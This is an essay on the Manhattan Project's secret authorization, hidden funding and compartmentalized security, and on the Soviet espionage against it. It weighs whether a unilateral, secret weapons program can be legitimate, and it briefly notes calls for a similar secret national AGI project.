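# Manhattan Project secrecy and the legitimacy of unilateral national weapons programs

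## What was the Manhattan Project, and what would make it legitimate?

The Manhattan Project was the secret program in which the United States, with help from Britain and Canada, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It cost about $2 billion and at its peak employed more than 125,000 people, many of whom did not know what they were making. The president approved the work without public debate, and only a few members of Congress knew of it. In August 1945 the United States dropped two bombs on Japanese cities. People have argued ever since about whether the bombs were necessary. Whether a government had any right to build and use them in this way is a separate question that is harder to define.

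### From fission to the Soviet bomb

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium nuclei broke into two roughly equal pieces when neutrons hit them. Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch calculated that each break released an enormous amount of energy, and Frisch named the process fission. A splitting nucleus also releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei and release more neutrons. This chain reaction produces heat for a power station when it is controlled, and can cause an explosion when it isn't.

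Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, had thought of the chain reaction before anyone knew of fission, and he feared that German scientists would use it to build a weapon for Hitler. In August 1939 he helped Albert Einstein write a letter of warning to President Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt set up a committee, and in February 1940 the government made its first outlay, $6,000. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's official history, counts Roosevelt's approval of this research as the first of the decisions that led to the bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The Manhattan Project* (2019), dates the project's start to late 1942 instead, noting that Einstein's letter did not ask anyone to build a bomb and that the early committees were only trying to find out whether fission had a military use. The date matters because officials later stressed the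 continuity between the early research and the bomb project, finding fear of a Nazi bomb easier to defend than what the project had become by 1945.

Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran wartime research for Roosevelt, at first doubted that a bomb was worth the money and the scientists. A British report of July 1941 helped change his mind. According to the report, a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium-235 and take about two years to build. Roosevelt handed construction to the Army in June 1942, and in December he approved the full production plants, funded through secret channels.

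Leslie Groves, an Army engineer who had helped to build the Pentagon, took command in September 1942. The project had several hundred sites. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated out uranium-235, the rare form that a bomb needs, and took 63 percent of the budget. Reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium, also a bomb fuel, for another 21 percent. Los Alamos, New Mexico, where the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the design of the weapons, accounted for only about 4 percent. The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, or Met Lab, worked on reactors, and Enrico Fermi's team there ran the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942. Most of the scientists' organized dissent would later come from Chicago too. Groves enforced compartmentalization, the rule that workers be told only what their own tasks required, so the women who turned dials on the Oak Ridge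 separators did not know that they were processing uranium.

Germany gave up pursuing a bomb while the Americans still believed they were in a race with it. Its Army Ordnance office reviewed the research in early 1942 and judged a bomb feasible, but too slow and expensive for a war that Germany expected to win soon, so Germany kept only a small reactor program. The Americans did not know this, and Wellerstein accepts that their fear was genuine in 1942. By late 1944, project officials were more or less convinced that there was no German bomb to worry about, but the work continued and Japan became the target.

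Roosevelt died in April 1945, and Groves and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, briefed his successor, Harry Truman, on the project. Stimson chaired the Interim Committee, a small appointed group that advised on the bomb's use and on postwar control. In June a committee of Met Lab scientists under the physicist James Franck urged a demonstration before any attack, but the Interim Committee rejected the idea. On July 16 Los Alamos scientists tested a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test Oppenheimer had named Trinity. It exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. An American bomber destroyed Hiroshima on August 6, killing about half the people in the city, some 90 percent of them civilians by Wellerstein's account. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan on August 8, and a second American bomb hit Nagasaki on August 9. Japan surrendered on August 14, and historians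 still dispute which of these events led it to do so.

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union opposed the plan. The Soviets, who had had spies inside the Manhattan Project, tested their own bomb in 1949.

### Legitimacy, legality and good results

Legitimacy is a government's right to make a decision that binds or endangers others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes this kind of definition from the one the sociologist Max Weber made famous, in which a regime is legitimate if people believe in it. By Weber's definition, an opinion poll could largely settle whether the Manhattan Project was legitimate, but if legitimacy is a right, everyone might approve of the project and still be wrong about whether the government had that right.

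An act can be both illegal and legitimate without contradiction. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 over Kosovo without prior approval from the UN Security Council, and an independent commission later called the campaign "illegal but legitimate" (the report is posted online by Balkan Witness). Many lawyers dispute that verdict.

The legitimacy of a decision also doesn't depend on its results. Congress and the states banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1919, and in 1933 the country decided that the ban had been a mistake and repealed it. The ban was still legitimate, because Congress and the states had followed the steps that the Constitution sets out. Likewise, Roosevelt's right to start the $2 billion project in 1942 doesn't depend on whether the bombs worked or whether they saved more lives than they took.

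Not every philosopher would agree. Jeremy Bentham thought that a law's legitimacy depends on whether it adds to citizens' happiness. But even Bentham's followers need some way to judge a decision before anyone knows its results.

### Five tests

Philosophers trace legitimacy to several sources. We can draw five tests for a secret weapons program from their arguments: authorization by a body entitled to give it, deliberation that includes dissent, publicity, accountability afterwards, and regard for the outsiders who bear the risk.

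Authorization is prior approval of a decision by someone entitled to give it. John Locke held that nobody can come under another's political power without consenting to it. Governments cannot ask everyone about every decision, so one later approach is to examine the rules under which officials act. John Rawls held that power is legitimate only when officials use it under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse. Roosevelt was an elected president in wartime, but people dispute whether that entitled him to commit the country to a new kind of weapon on his own or whether Congress had to agree as well. Approval that a legislature or public gives afterward is retrospective ratification, which is worth less than prior approval because refusing it cannot undo the destruction of a city.

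Deliberation that hears dissent means that someone argues the other side before the decision and that the people deciding listen. One reason for it is respect for the people the decision binds. Another is that it may produce better decisions. Hélène Landemore, drawing on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, argues that a group with varied perspectives can outperform a group of experts. In the case of the bomb, Wellerstein writes, all information went from Bush to Roosevelt, and the project might very easily have started late or not at all if more people had been involved. Opponents of the bomb will see this as a strong argument for deliberation, while people who think the bomb ended the war will see it as a reason to limit who takes part.

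Publicity is the requirement that a government be able to publicly state and defend its policy, or at least its policy of keeping something secret. Immanuel Kant wrote in 1795 that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if the principle behind them is incompatible with publicity. This requirement still allows secrets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a police operation against the mafia. Announcing the date would ruin the operation, but that hardly makes it unjust, and the police can openly defend the general practice of keeping such dates secret. A government at war can likewise defend hiding its weapon designs.

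Almost any policy passes the publicity test if one phrases its principle vaguely enough. "Governments may keep military secrets in wartime" passes easily. "A president may build a weapon that destroys cities and tell almost nobody in Congress" describes the same program but is much harder to defend. The philosopher David Luban suggests asking why publicity would defeat a policy, and counting that against the policy only if the grounds are at least partly morally justifiable. Had Roosevelt announced the project in 1942, Germany might have expanded its own, which is no argument against secrecy, but it would be an argument against secrecy if Congress would have balked because it had a right to control the money. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick took nearly the opposite view from Kant's. He thought that secrecy could make an otherwise wrong act right, and that this doctrine should itself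 stay fairly secret, which would prevent citizens from even debating how much secrecy to allow.

Accountability afterwards means that the people who made a decision have to explain it to somebody with the power to respond, such as voters or a legislature. Ratification alone is not enough, because a legislature can ratify a decision without asking how it was made. Accountability also depends heavily on records. Wellerstein told Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that Stimson and the Army chief of staff, George Marshall, approved the order to use the bomb, and that he had found no contemporary evidence that Truman saw it. If historians are still working out who approved what, voters in 1948 had little information with which to judge Truman's part in the decision.

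A weapons program also endangers people who have no vote in the country that runs it. The residents of Hiroshima are the clearest example. Allen Buchanan sets a minimum standard of justice for how states treat one another. On borders, Arash Abizadeh goes further, arguing that they coerce the foreigners they keep out, so foreigners should have a say in border policy. If his argument holds for borders, it is hard to see why it would not also apply to nuclear weapons. Some Americans had no say in the project either. In Dayton, Ohio, it turned a former playhouse into a plant for polonium, which is highly radioactive and toxic, and the neighbors did not know.

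### Why the same facts produce different verdicts

People who agree on the facts of the Manhattan Project can still disagree about whether it was legitimate. Much of the disagreement is about how much procedure and results matter. A pure proceduralist thinks a fair process is all that makes a decision legitimate, and so would object to the project's closed deliberation whatever it achieved. An instrumentalist thinks procedures are only a means to good outcomes, and may accept a closed process that kept Hitler from having the only bomb. Many philosophers combine the two views and disagree about how much weight to give each.

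The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Ross Mittiga and Fabienne Peter with pressing the question of whether undemocratic decisions can be legitimate in emergencies such as climate change and pandemics, when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence about what to do is robust, and the democratic process is failing to act. In 1942 the threat certainly looked enormous. The evidence was shakier, since Bush's forecast for the first bombs slipped from 1944 to the first half of 1945 between June and December 1942. The democratic process could hardly have failed to act, because nobody had put the matter before it. The original emergency ended when Germany surrendered in May 1945, although the war with Japan continued, so the project's legitimacy depends a good deal on the date at which one judges it.

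People also differ over whose interests count. A political nationalist thinks legitimacy is for a nation state's institutions to decide, and that harm to foreigners, however wrong, is a separate question. Someone who thinks foreigners' rights bear on legitimacy may decide that the danger to them outweighs everything else.

### Acting without the public, and acting without other states

A unilateral weapons program is one that a state starts and directs without the agreement of the other states it affects. A government can also act alone at home, by keeping its own legislature and public out of a decision. Secrecy at home and unilateral action abroad often go together, but they need not. A parliament could openly debate and vote for a bomb that terrifies every neighboring country. Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to cooperate on the atomic work without the knowledge of voters in either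 country. The Manhattan Project still counts as unilateral, because the United States directed it and neither Japan nor the Soviet Union had agreed to it.

In a passage reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the official historian calls secrecy "a blessing in disguise" because it allowed decisions "with little regard for normal peacetime political considerations". Those considerations include much of what authorization and deliberation are meant to protect.

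The same combination of speed and secrecy now attracts people planning for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI able to do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. The Manhattan Project completed its production phase in two and a half years, still the record for any national nuclear weapons program. Calls for new Manhattan Projects are common, and Wellerstein lists solar power, cybersecurity and cancer among the subjects. AGI planners see closer parallels, since they worry that a rival state will get there first, expect the work to need industrial quantities of money and electricity, and in some cases want the government to run it in secret. Critics of such a project can cite what Wellerstein says the comparison usually leaves out, including the original's undemocratic character, its vast budget overruns and the unsettled question of whether it left the world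 better or worse.

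## How was the bomb authorized and paid for without open debate?

President Roosevelt authorized the atomic bomb privately and in stages, usually at Vannevar Bush's request. Congress supplied the money, but almost none of its members knew what it was for. Officials did not brief congressional leaders on the bomb until 1944, more than a year after Roosevelt had approved the factories to make it.

### Roosevelt's decisions, 1941 and 1942

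On October 9, 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor, Bush told Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace what the British had found. He covered the likely cost and timing of a bomb and stressed how uncertain all of it was. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible, but only on research and development. According to Gosling's official history, Bush could find out whether a bomb was feasible and what it would cost, and could ask the Army about construction, but needed the president's further approval before producing anything. Roosevelt also indicated that he would find the money, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018).

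Only five people sat on the Top Policy Group, which handled broad policy: Bush, his deputy James Conant, Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff. The history kept by the Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI) describes a conference on December 16, 1941, that approved these arrangements. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's August 1945 account, copied on Atomic Archive, lists only Wallace, Stimson and Bush from the group at that conference, plus a man from the Budget Bureau. The group included no member of Congress and not even the secretary of the navy. Bush recalled that when he asked Roosevelt about bringing the navy secretary in, Roosevelt gave a strange smile and said, "No, I guess not, not now," according to Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data.

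Roosevelt approved production of a bomb the next year. On June 17, 1942, Bush and Conant sent him a report that described the necessary plants in detail and predicted a bomb by early 1944. They estimated that five to ten kilograms of uranium-235 or plutonium would explode with the force of several thousand tons of TNT. Roosevelt's approval survives only as a scrawl on the cover letter, "VB OK FDR". Bush and Conant did not specify whether the bomb was for deterring Germany, for a demonstration or for a first strike, so Roosevelt approved the plants without settling how the bomb would be used.

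The Army's Corps of Engineers, which knew how to build large plants, joined the project to handle production. On December 28 Roosevelt approved full-scale plants for plutonium and for gaseous diffusion, a method of separating uranium isotopes. Bush's report that month itemized $500 million in spending.

Wellerstein thinks that the decisions of 1939 and 1941 get too much attention and the production decision of mid-1942 too little. Several countries had research programs during the war, but only the United States turned its program into an industry, and without that step it would have ended the war with data but no bomb. If he is right, 1942 was also the year in which it mattered most whether anyone besides the president agreed. Few people would expect a legislature to vote on a grant like the $400,000 that the project's committee gave the physicist Ernest Lawrence two days after the December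 1941 conference. Building whole factory towns to make a new class of weapon is a much bigger commitment and is hard to abandon halfway.

It is hard to date the United States' decision to build the bomb. Wellerstein points to June 1942, the National Constitution Center says Roosevelt officially approved the project that January, and approval for the full-scale plants did not come until December. Unlike a declaration of war, which has a date and a roll-call vote, Roosevelt's approvals were a series of private notes and conversations, and historians have had to work out afterward which of them counted.

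It is also uncertain how far the decisions were Roosevelt's own. Bush often brought the president an idea, got his approval and then presented it to others as the president's, because people who might argue with Bush could not argue with Roosevelt. But Roosevelt often went against Bush on relations with Britain. In the secret Quebec Agreement of August 1943, he and Winston Churchill promised that neither country would use the bomb against anyone without the other's consent. This gave Churchill a veto over the bomb's use six months before anyone briefed the leaders of Congress on it.

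### Hiding the money

The earliest research ran on small sums and on money that Congress had left to the president's discretion. Factories needed far more, but when Leslie Groves took command in September 1942, nobody expected the whole project to cost as much as $100 million. Groves, who had been helping to run all of the Army's construction, wrote in his memoir that this was much less than his office spent in a normal week, a line that Isegoria's *It was much less than our total over-all spending in a normal week* (2025) takes as its title. By December the itemized figure was five times higher. Anyone who approved the project in the summer of 1942 did so at an expected cost of roughly a twentieth of the $2 billion it eventually took.

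The United States spent around $300 billion on the war, in the dollars of the time. The bomb accounted for less than 1 percent of that, which partly explains how officials could hide it in the accounts.

Groves described the funding method to the journalist Stephane Groueff in an interview on the website Voices of the Manhattan Project. A bill might provide $55 million for something that needed $50 million, on the understanding that the other $5 million would go to the bomb. Some of the first money came from an appropriation for speeding up military procurement, which Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson controlled, and some came from surplus construction funds. The Army told the congressional committee that it would move the money, and the committee's leaders told their colleagues, in Groves's words, "This is all right, don't ask any questions."

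Groves also remembered telling a committee, at a hearing on Army construction, that he wanted a large reserve in case the military's plans changed. The chairman offered him an extra billion dollars, saying the committee trusted him not to spend it unless he had to. Groves believed that much of this surplus indirectly got the Manhattan Project started, though he admitted he didn't know.

Patterson's account is better evidence than Groves's because he wrote it at the time, for his own boss. In the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), dated February 25, he told Stimson that the money had come from funds for the Corps of Engineers and for "Expediting Production". When the department wanted more, its witnesses had told the House subcommittee on military appropriations about the project "in a general way" and said it was the reason for the large amounts. Patterson and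 Marshall had both testified about it off the record in closed sessions. So some rank-and-file members knew that the Army had a very expensive secret project, and voted to fund it without learning what it was.

### What the leaders of Congress learned in 1944

By 1944 the project had outgrown this kind of borrowing, and the administration asked congressional leaders for a large sum for the bomb. On February 18 Stimson, Marshall and Bush met three House leaders: Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin. On June 10 Stimson and Bush met four senators: the party leaders, Alben Barkley and Wallace White, and two senior members of the Appropriations Committee, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. Four of the seven legislators were Democrats and three were Republicans.

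Catie Edmondson, who covers Congress for the *New York Times*, searched for the records of these meetings and published an article about her search in January 2024. She discussed it that spring in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. She found that the officials asked the leaders to hide the money and to tamp down any questions or debate about it. One senator was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and told not to let even his staff know where he was going. Rayburn had never heard of Bush. Marshall's presence made a great impression in the House, and Stimson wrote in his diary that he was disappointed Marshall could not also come to the Senate meeting. Thomas wrote in a memoir that he had not known the word "fission" until that day, and that he was astonished to learn of a bomb with tens of thousands of times the power of TNT that one plane could drop.

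The leaders did as the officials asked. Congress passed about $800 million for the bomb inside the annual military appropriations bill, under the heading "expediting production". The accompanying report had a paragraph about giving the armed forces modern equipment. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found that nobody had questioned the item. One senator objected to a different provision, which he thought was unrelated to military spending. Elsewhere in the report, members discussed cadet training and the ratio of officers to maintenance staff in the air forces. Edmondson did not obtain the bill itself until after her article came out.

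The historian Barton Bernstein was scathing about the article. *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2024) quotes his complaint that most of what Edmondson reported had long been known, that she had ignored decades of scholarship, and that she had made a number of errors. His complaint about novelty makes the basic story more credible, since it means other historians had already found the hidden appropriation. Edmondson's reading of the debates is still useful here because it bears on whether Congress deliberated at all.

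Accounts differ on how many legislators knew. Statecraft's introduction gives eight, and Edmondson says "seven or eight" in the interview. Seven is the better figure for the 1944 briefings because it matches the number of legislators named. Any total is imprecise, since Patterson's subcommittee knew of a huge secret project but not that it was a bomb.

### The members who asked

Senator Harry Truman came close to uncovering the project in 1943. He chaired a committee that investigated waste and profiteering in war production, and he had started asking about a plant near Pasco, Washington, the Hanford plutonium works. On June 17, Secretary of War Henry Stimson telephoned him. In the call, quoted in HISTORY.com's *FDR’s secretary of war stifles Truman’s inquiry into suspicious defense plant* (2009), Stimson said that the plant was part of a very important secret development. Truman cut him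 off, saying "you won't have to say another word to me" and that he needed to know only that Stimson thought it was all right.

Truman's deference shows how much the system relied on one man's word, though it is usually told as a story about patriotism. Truman ran the Senate's main check on war spending, and he dropped the question without learning what the plant made or what it cost. His committee was somewhat harder to satisfy. According to Patterson's memo, it "at one time" decided to visit Pasco. The War Department refused, and Stimson and the committee exchanged letters about it.

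Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House military appropriations subcommittee, gave the Army more trouble. He regularly turned up at military sites, at his own expense, to look for waste. Patterson talked him out of his demand to see the project in early 1944, but by February 1945 Engel had lost patience.

Patterson's memo describes what Congress had heard by then. Members were hearing about the project from their constituents, and there were rumors of great waste. About two weeks earlier, Patterson had asked another House subcommittee, which handled requests for additional money, to let him move other War Department funds into "Expediting Production". He told its members that the project was highly secret, that the president had ordered it, that it was most important to winning the war, and that it had cost $1.2 billion so far. He declined to answer several other questions, and the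 members raised no opposition. Groves said in the interview with Groueff that in the early days Congress "would have raised the roof" if a witness had refused, on orders, to answer.

On February 24 Patterson and Groves met Engel in the office of John Taber, a senior Republican on the Appropriations Committee. Richard Wigglesworth, another Republican, also attended. Patterson scolded Engel for having dictated a letter about the project to a stenographer. He vouched for the work by pointing to Bush and the companies holding the contracts, and told the congressmen that he did not know the nature of the project himself. Engel replied that he had a duty to find out what the War Department was spending public money on, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. The House was due to debate the spending bill four days later.

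The War Department made concessions on routine matters, none of which would have revealed what the factories made. Taber and Wigglesworth, whom Patterson found "most friendly", urged him to let Engel see a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads, housing and factories. Patterson recommended this to Stimson, believing it would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also suggested a tour for two senators and two congressmen of outstanding discretion, whom the congressional leaders would choose.

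Roosevelt approved a congressional visit to Oak Ridge but died before it took place, and Truman let it go ahead. Engel, Taber and three other members of the House Appropriations Committee toured the site in May 1945, after Germany had surrendered and less than three months before Hiroshima. Groves wrote that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money. Edmondson found no record of what Engel thought, and she warns that Groves's stories may not be fully reliable.

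### What the Constitution requires

Article I of the Constitution allows the government to take money from the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". It also requires the government to publish "a regular Statement and Account" of its receipts and spending "from time to time".

The administration's legal position on appropriations was fairly strong in 1944. Both houses passed the bill and the president signed it. A bomb is military equipment, and the phrase "expediting production" is broad enough to cover a factory that makes one. Courts do not strike down laws because legislators failed to understand them.

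The funding from 1942 and 1943 is harder to defend. Since 1809 a federal statute has required officials to spend each appropriation only on the purposes for which Congress made it. If Congress voted $55 million for one purpose and officials intended from the start to spend $5 million of it on another, an informal agreement with a committee chairman would not make that legal, because a chairman cannot amend a statute by himself. Money voted for the vague purpose of "Expediting Production" is less of a problem than money voted for a specific job.

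The requirement to publish accounts seems the more serious obstacle, though how serious depends largely on the meaning of "from time to time". George Mason, one of the Constitution's best-known opponents, attacked the phrase at Virginia's ratifying convention in 1788. He accepted that military operations and diplomacy sometimes needed secrecy, but he denied that the government should ever conceal how it spent the people's money. His side lost the argument over the wording, and the phrase can be read as allowing the government to delay an account until a war is over. Truman announced the total cost on the day of the Hiroshima bombing.

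The Constitution's text supports a good reply. Article I also requires each house of Congress to publish a journal of its proceedings, and it expressly lets the house leave out whatever it judges to require secrecy. The sentence about spending contains no such exception, though the framers evidently knew how to write one. And even if late accounts are acceptable, it is doubtful whether a heading that leads readers to think of ordinary equipment counts as an account.

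No court ever ruled on the Manhattan Project's funding, and people who did not know about the project could hardly sue over it. The Supreme Court came closest to ruling on secret spending in *United States v. Richardson* (1974), in which a taxpayer demanded published accounts of the Central Intelligence Agency's spending. The Court held, by five votes to four, that he had no standing to sue, so it never decided what the Constitution's Statement and Account Clause requires.

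Hidden budgets became normal. The reporter Tim Weiner, whose book *Blank Check* Edmondson cites, treats the 1944 item as the first "black budget". The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) lists such budgets, along with minimal notice to Congress, among the practices that the project pioneered or refined. The historian Garry Wills goes much further, tracing the whole growth of presidential power and government secrecy to the bomb and Roosevelt's secret funding of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Bomb Power* (2010), a review of his book, finds this thesis "not always clear or consistent". Weiner's narrower claim about budgets is easier to believe.

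### Could the leaders consent for everyone else?

Even if the 1944 appropriation was legal, it may have been inadequate as authorization. The argument for the administration is that Congress did approve it, through the leaders its members had chosen.

There are good arguments for this. Legislatures delegate constantly, and members vote on hundreds of items they haven't read because they trust the committee that did. The leaders came from both parties. Congress had 531 members, and telling all of them would probably have leaked the secret to Germany. Even with only seven told, it nearly got out. Rayburn told a historian that he once saw one of the seven talking to a reporter and looking guilty. Rayburn took the reporter aside and told him that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter didn't. Many members also seemed content not to know. Truman said outright that he was, and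 the subcommittee that questioned Patterson approved more spending after he refused to answer.

People can leave a decision to someone else only if they know it exists. A member of Congress who trusts a committee on the purchase of tanks can still read its report, question the chairman or offer an amendment. In 1944 the officials asked the leaders to head off such questions, and the report gave members no reason to think of any. Most members did not know there was a secret, so they could not choose whether to waive their right to know. Truman could waive his because Stimson had told him there was one, while Engel, who also knew, refused to waive his.

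The leaders' own consent was also weaker than it looks, because they had no staff or independent expert to consult. Everything Thomas knew about fission came from the people asking him for the money. Roosevelt had approved the plants more than a year earlier, so the leaders were partly ratifying a decision already made, and refusing would have meant abandoning half-built factories in the middle of a war.

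Congress could have voted openly on the secrecy itself, through a bill that set aside a sum for secret weapons and named the members who would oversee it for the rest. Each house could also have debated behind closed doors. The bill would have told an enemy little, since every country at war had secret weapons, although a figure of $800 million might have made German intelligence curious. Such a vote would have given the seven members a real mandate to keep a secret, though the rest of Congress would still not have known that it was a weapon capable of destroying a city.

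Congress would very probably have approved the secrecy if asked, which is a reason to think the administration would have lost little by asking. People sometimes use the same prediction to defend not asking, but it supports that defense no better.

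## What did the secrecy achieve, and whom did it shut out?

In March 1942 Roosevelt sent Vannevar Bush a note asking for "absolute secrecy", and over the next three years officials took this to mean hiding even the existence of a secret project. Their stated aim was to keep Germany and Japan from learning that the Allies were interested in atomic weapons, speeding up their own work, and sending spies and saboteurs, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history. They also wanted the bomb to come as a surprise. Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, adds a reason they did not state publicly. The project's leaders thought that Germany probably couldn't stop the bomb by finding out about it, but that Congress could, by cutting off the money or forcing a public debate.

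### The physicists' own silence

Physicists started keeping secrets before the government did. In early 1939 Leo Szilard asked Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris not to publish on the chain reaction. Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Joliot-Curie's team published that spring and showed that fission released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. A week after the team's second article appeared, Germany held a secret meeting on fission.

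Voluntary silence worked better once Europe was at war. In April 1940 the National Research Council set up a committee that got most American scientists to hold back papers on uranium fission. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) describes two results that Szilard helped keep out of print: the idea of making what we now call plutonium and using it in a bomb, and Fermi's finding that graphite could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor. German physicists measured graphite wrongly and gave up on it, which left them dependent on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

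This may be the most useful effect of secrecy in the war, but it's uncertain whether secrecy caused it. Soviet physicists published a correct figure for graphite in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans apparently never noticed. They might have missed Fermi's paper too if it had been published.

Withholding information could also give secrets away. Soviet scientists noticed that well-known American physicists had stopped publishing, and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb. The first version of the Smyth Report, the government's public account of August 1945, included a sentence on reactor poisoning, in which some fission products absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials had meant to keep this out and cut the sentence from the second version, but Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and found the omission.

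### Rules for insiders and the press

The Army applied compartmentalization to objects as well as to people. It split up plant blueprints so that nobody could see the whole, and told firms not to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place. In June 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who ran the Met Lab, agreed to limit what Chicago and Los Alamos could tell each other, ruling out weapons, production reactors and schedules. As a result, Chicago scientists who would later argue about the bomb's use had no official way to learn when it would be ready.

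Many scientists hated compartmentalization. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, complaining that the policy meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". Szilard told Congress after the war that the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier if people in separate compartments had been able to combine what they knew. That would have been around the start of 1944, while Germany was still fighting. Groves thought compartmentalization made people more efficient because they had to "stick to their knitting".

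Szilard's figure is impossible to check, and he was not neutral about Groves, but the kind of failure he described did occur. For two years the Americans didn't consider using fast neutrons in a uranium-235 bomb, although such a bomb needs them to work. British scientists had worked this out, but Lyman Briggs, who ran the early American committee, filed their report away without showing it to his own scientists. Ord blames a badly run committee, and all this happened before Groves arrived. Still, a mistake like Briggs's lasts longer when few people can notice it. James Franck of the Met Lab thought that the Army officers had been right to be unrelenting, and that the country had wasted talent and lost time as a result.

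Clearances were supposed to keep spies out, but officials sometimes overrode security doubts because they needed physicists. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party". Groves ordered his clearance the next month anyway. Bush had done much the same in 1942 for Compton, whom the Navy refused to clear because of petitions he had signed. Bush reasoned that the subject was already attracting speculation, so it was safer to bring suspect scientists into the project, where they would be under oath and could be watched. He even thought it might eventually make sense to include "practically every physicist in the country".

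The press cooperated voluntarily. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked every editor and broadcaster not to mention atomic energy, uranium, plutonium and several other elements. Groves had feared that such a request might do more harm than good, understandably, since it showed every newsroom in the country which subject mattered. The request mostly worked. Later that year some Tennessee newspapers quoted the head of the state's draft system on secret production of a weapon "that possibly might be the one to end the war", and the censors got the story withdrawn before many people had read it.

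Officials used cover stories when silence wasn't enough. They gave workers at Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant a plausible but false account of the process and the product. After the Trinity test, the Army told newspapers that an ammunition magazine had exploded.

### Leaks and spies

Security officers investigated more than 1,500 leaks, about 100 suspected cases of espionage and about 200 of sabotage, according to the project's internal history, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes. Most of the leaks were careless talk. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, and officers traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. These totals mainly measure how hard the officers looked, and they leave out any leaks the officers missed.

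The Manhattan Project's counterintelligence agents missed the most damaging spies. In 1944 the officials who compiled the project's internal history believed that prompt action had "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, quotes this from a page that the government had overlooked when it declassified the rest. On the same page, the officials praise the agents' skill at disguise, including one who worked as a hotel clerk for over two years.

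The agents did have some successes. In 1943 they identified employees of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley who were passing information to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The laboratory fired them, and the Army drafted those it could and gave them jobs where they could do no damage. *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (Klehr and Haynes) describes how the FBI and Army intelligence also identified Clarence Hiskey, a project chemist, as a Soviet spy. But *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that security officers at Los Alamos, where scientists were developing the bomb, read mail and listened to phone calls without catching a single spy.

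At least four people at Los Alamos spied for the Soviets. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, came with the British team in 1944. He gave the Soviets a sketch of the plutonium bomb showing its components and dimensions, and explained implosion, the method of setting it off by squeezing the plutonium with explosives. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, decided at 19 to pass on what he knew of the same design. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant and machinist, supplied details of the shaped explosives. Historians named the fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, in 2019. Compartmentalization could limit what Greenglass saw, but it was little use against a physicist like Fuchs, who needed the secrets to do his job.

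Soviet intelligence also learned about the bomb through Britain. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official, sent Moscow a summary of the British report on the bomb, weeks before Bush took its findings to Roosevelt. By early 1942 Soviet intelligence knew that the Americans were working on a bomb too, about two years before the speaker of the House did. The government kept its secret better from most of Congress and the public than from the Soviet Union. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel was still relying on rumors. He had heard that scientists had won Roosevelt over to the idea of "breaking down the atom" and that a barrel of the stuff would keep Berlin burning for a year.

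Lavrentii Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, suspected that the reports were disinformation meant to lure the Soviet Union into wasting a huge amount of money. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of the historian David Holloway's book, Soviet leaders didn't grasp how much the bomb would matter until the United States had used it. Stalin then told his chief bomb scientist, Igor Kurchatov, to ask for whatever he liked.

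### How much time did the spies save?

Ord reports that historians often credit the spies with bringing the first Soviet test, in August 1949, forward by one to two years. Carnegie Quarterly gives 1951 or 1952 as the best estimates of when the Soviets could have built a bomb without intelligence from spies, which implies a gain of two or three years. Wellerstein doubts that anyone can estimate the time saved, because Soviet scientists didn't fully trust the material and redid all the work themselves.

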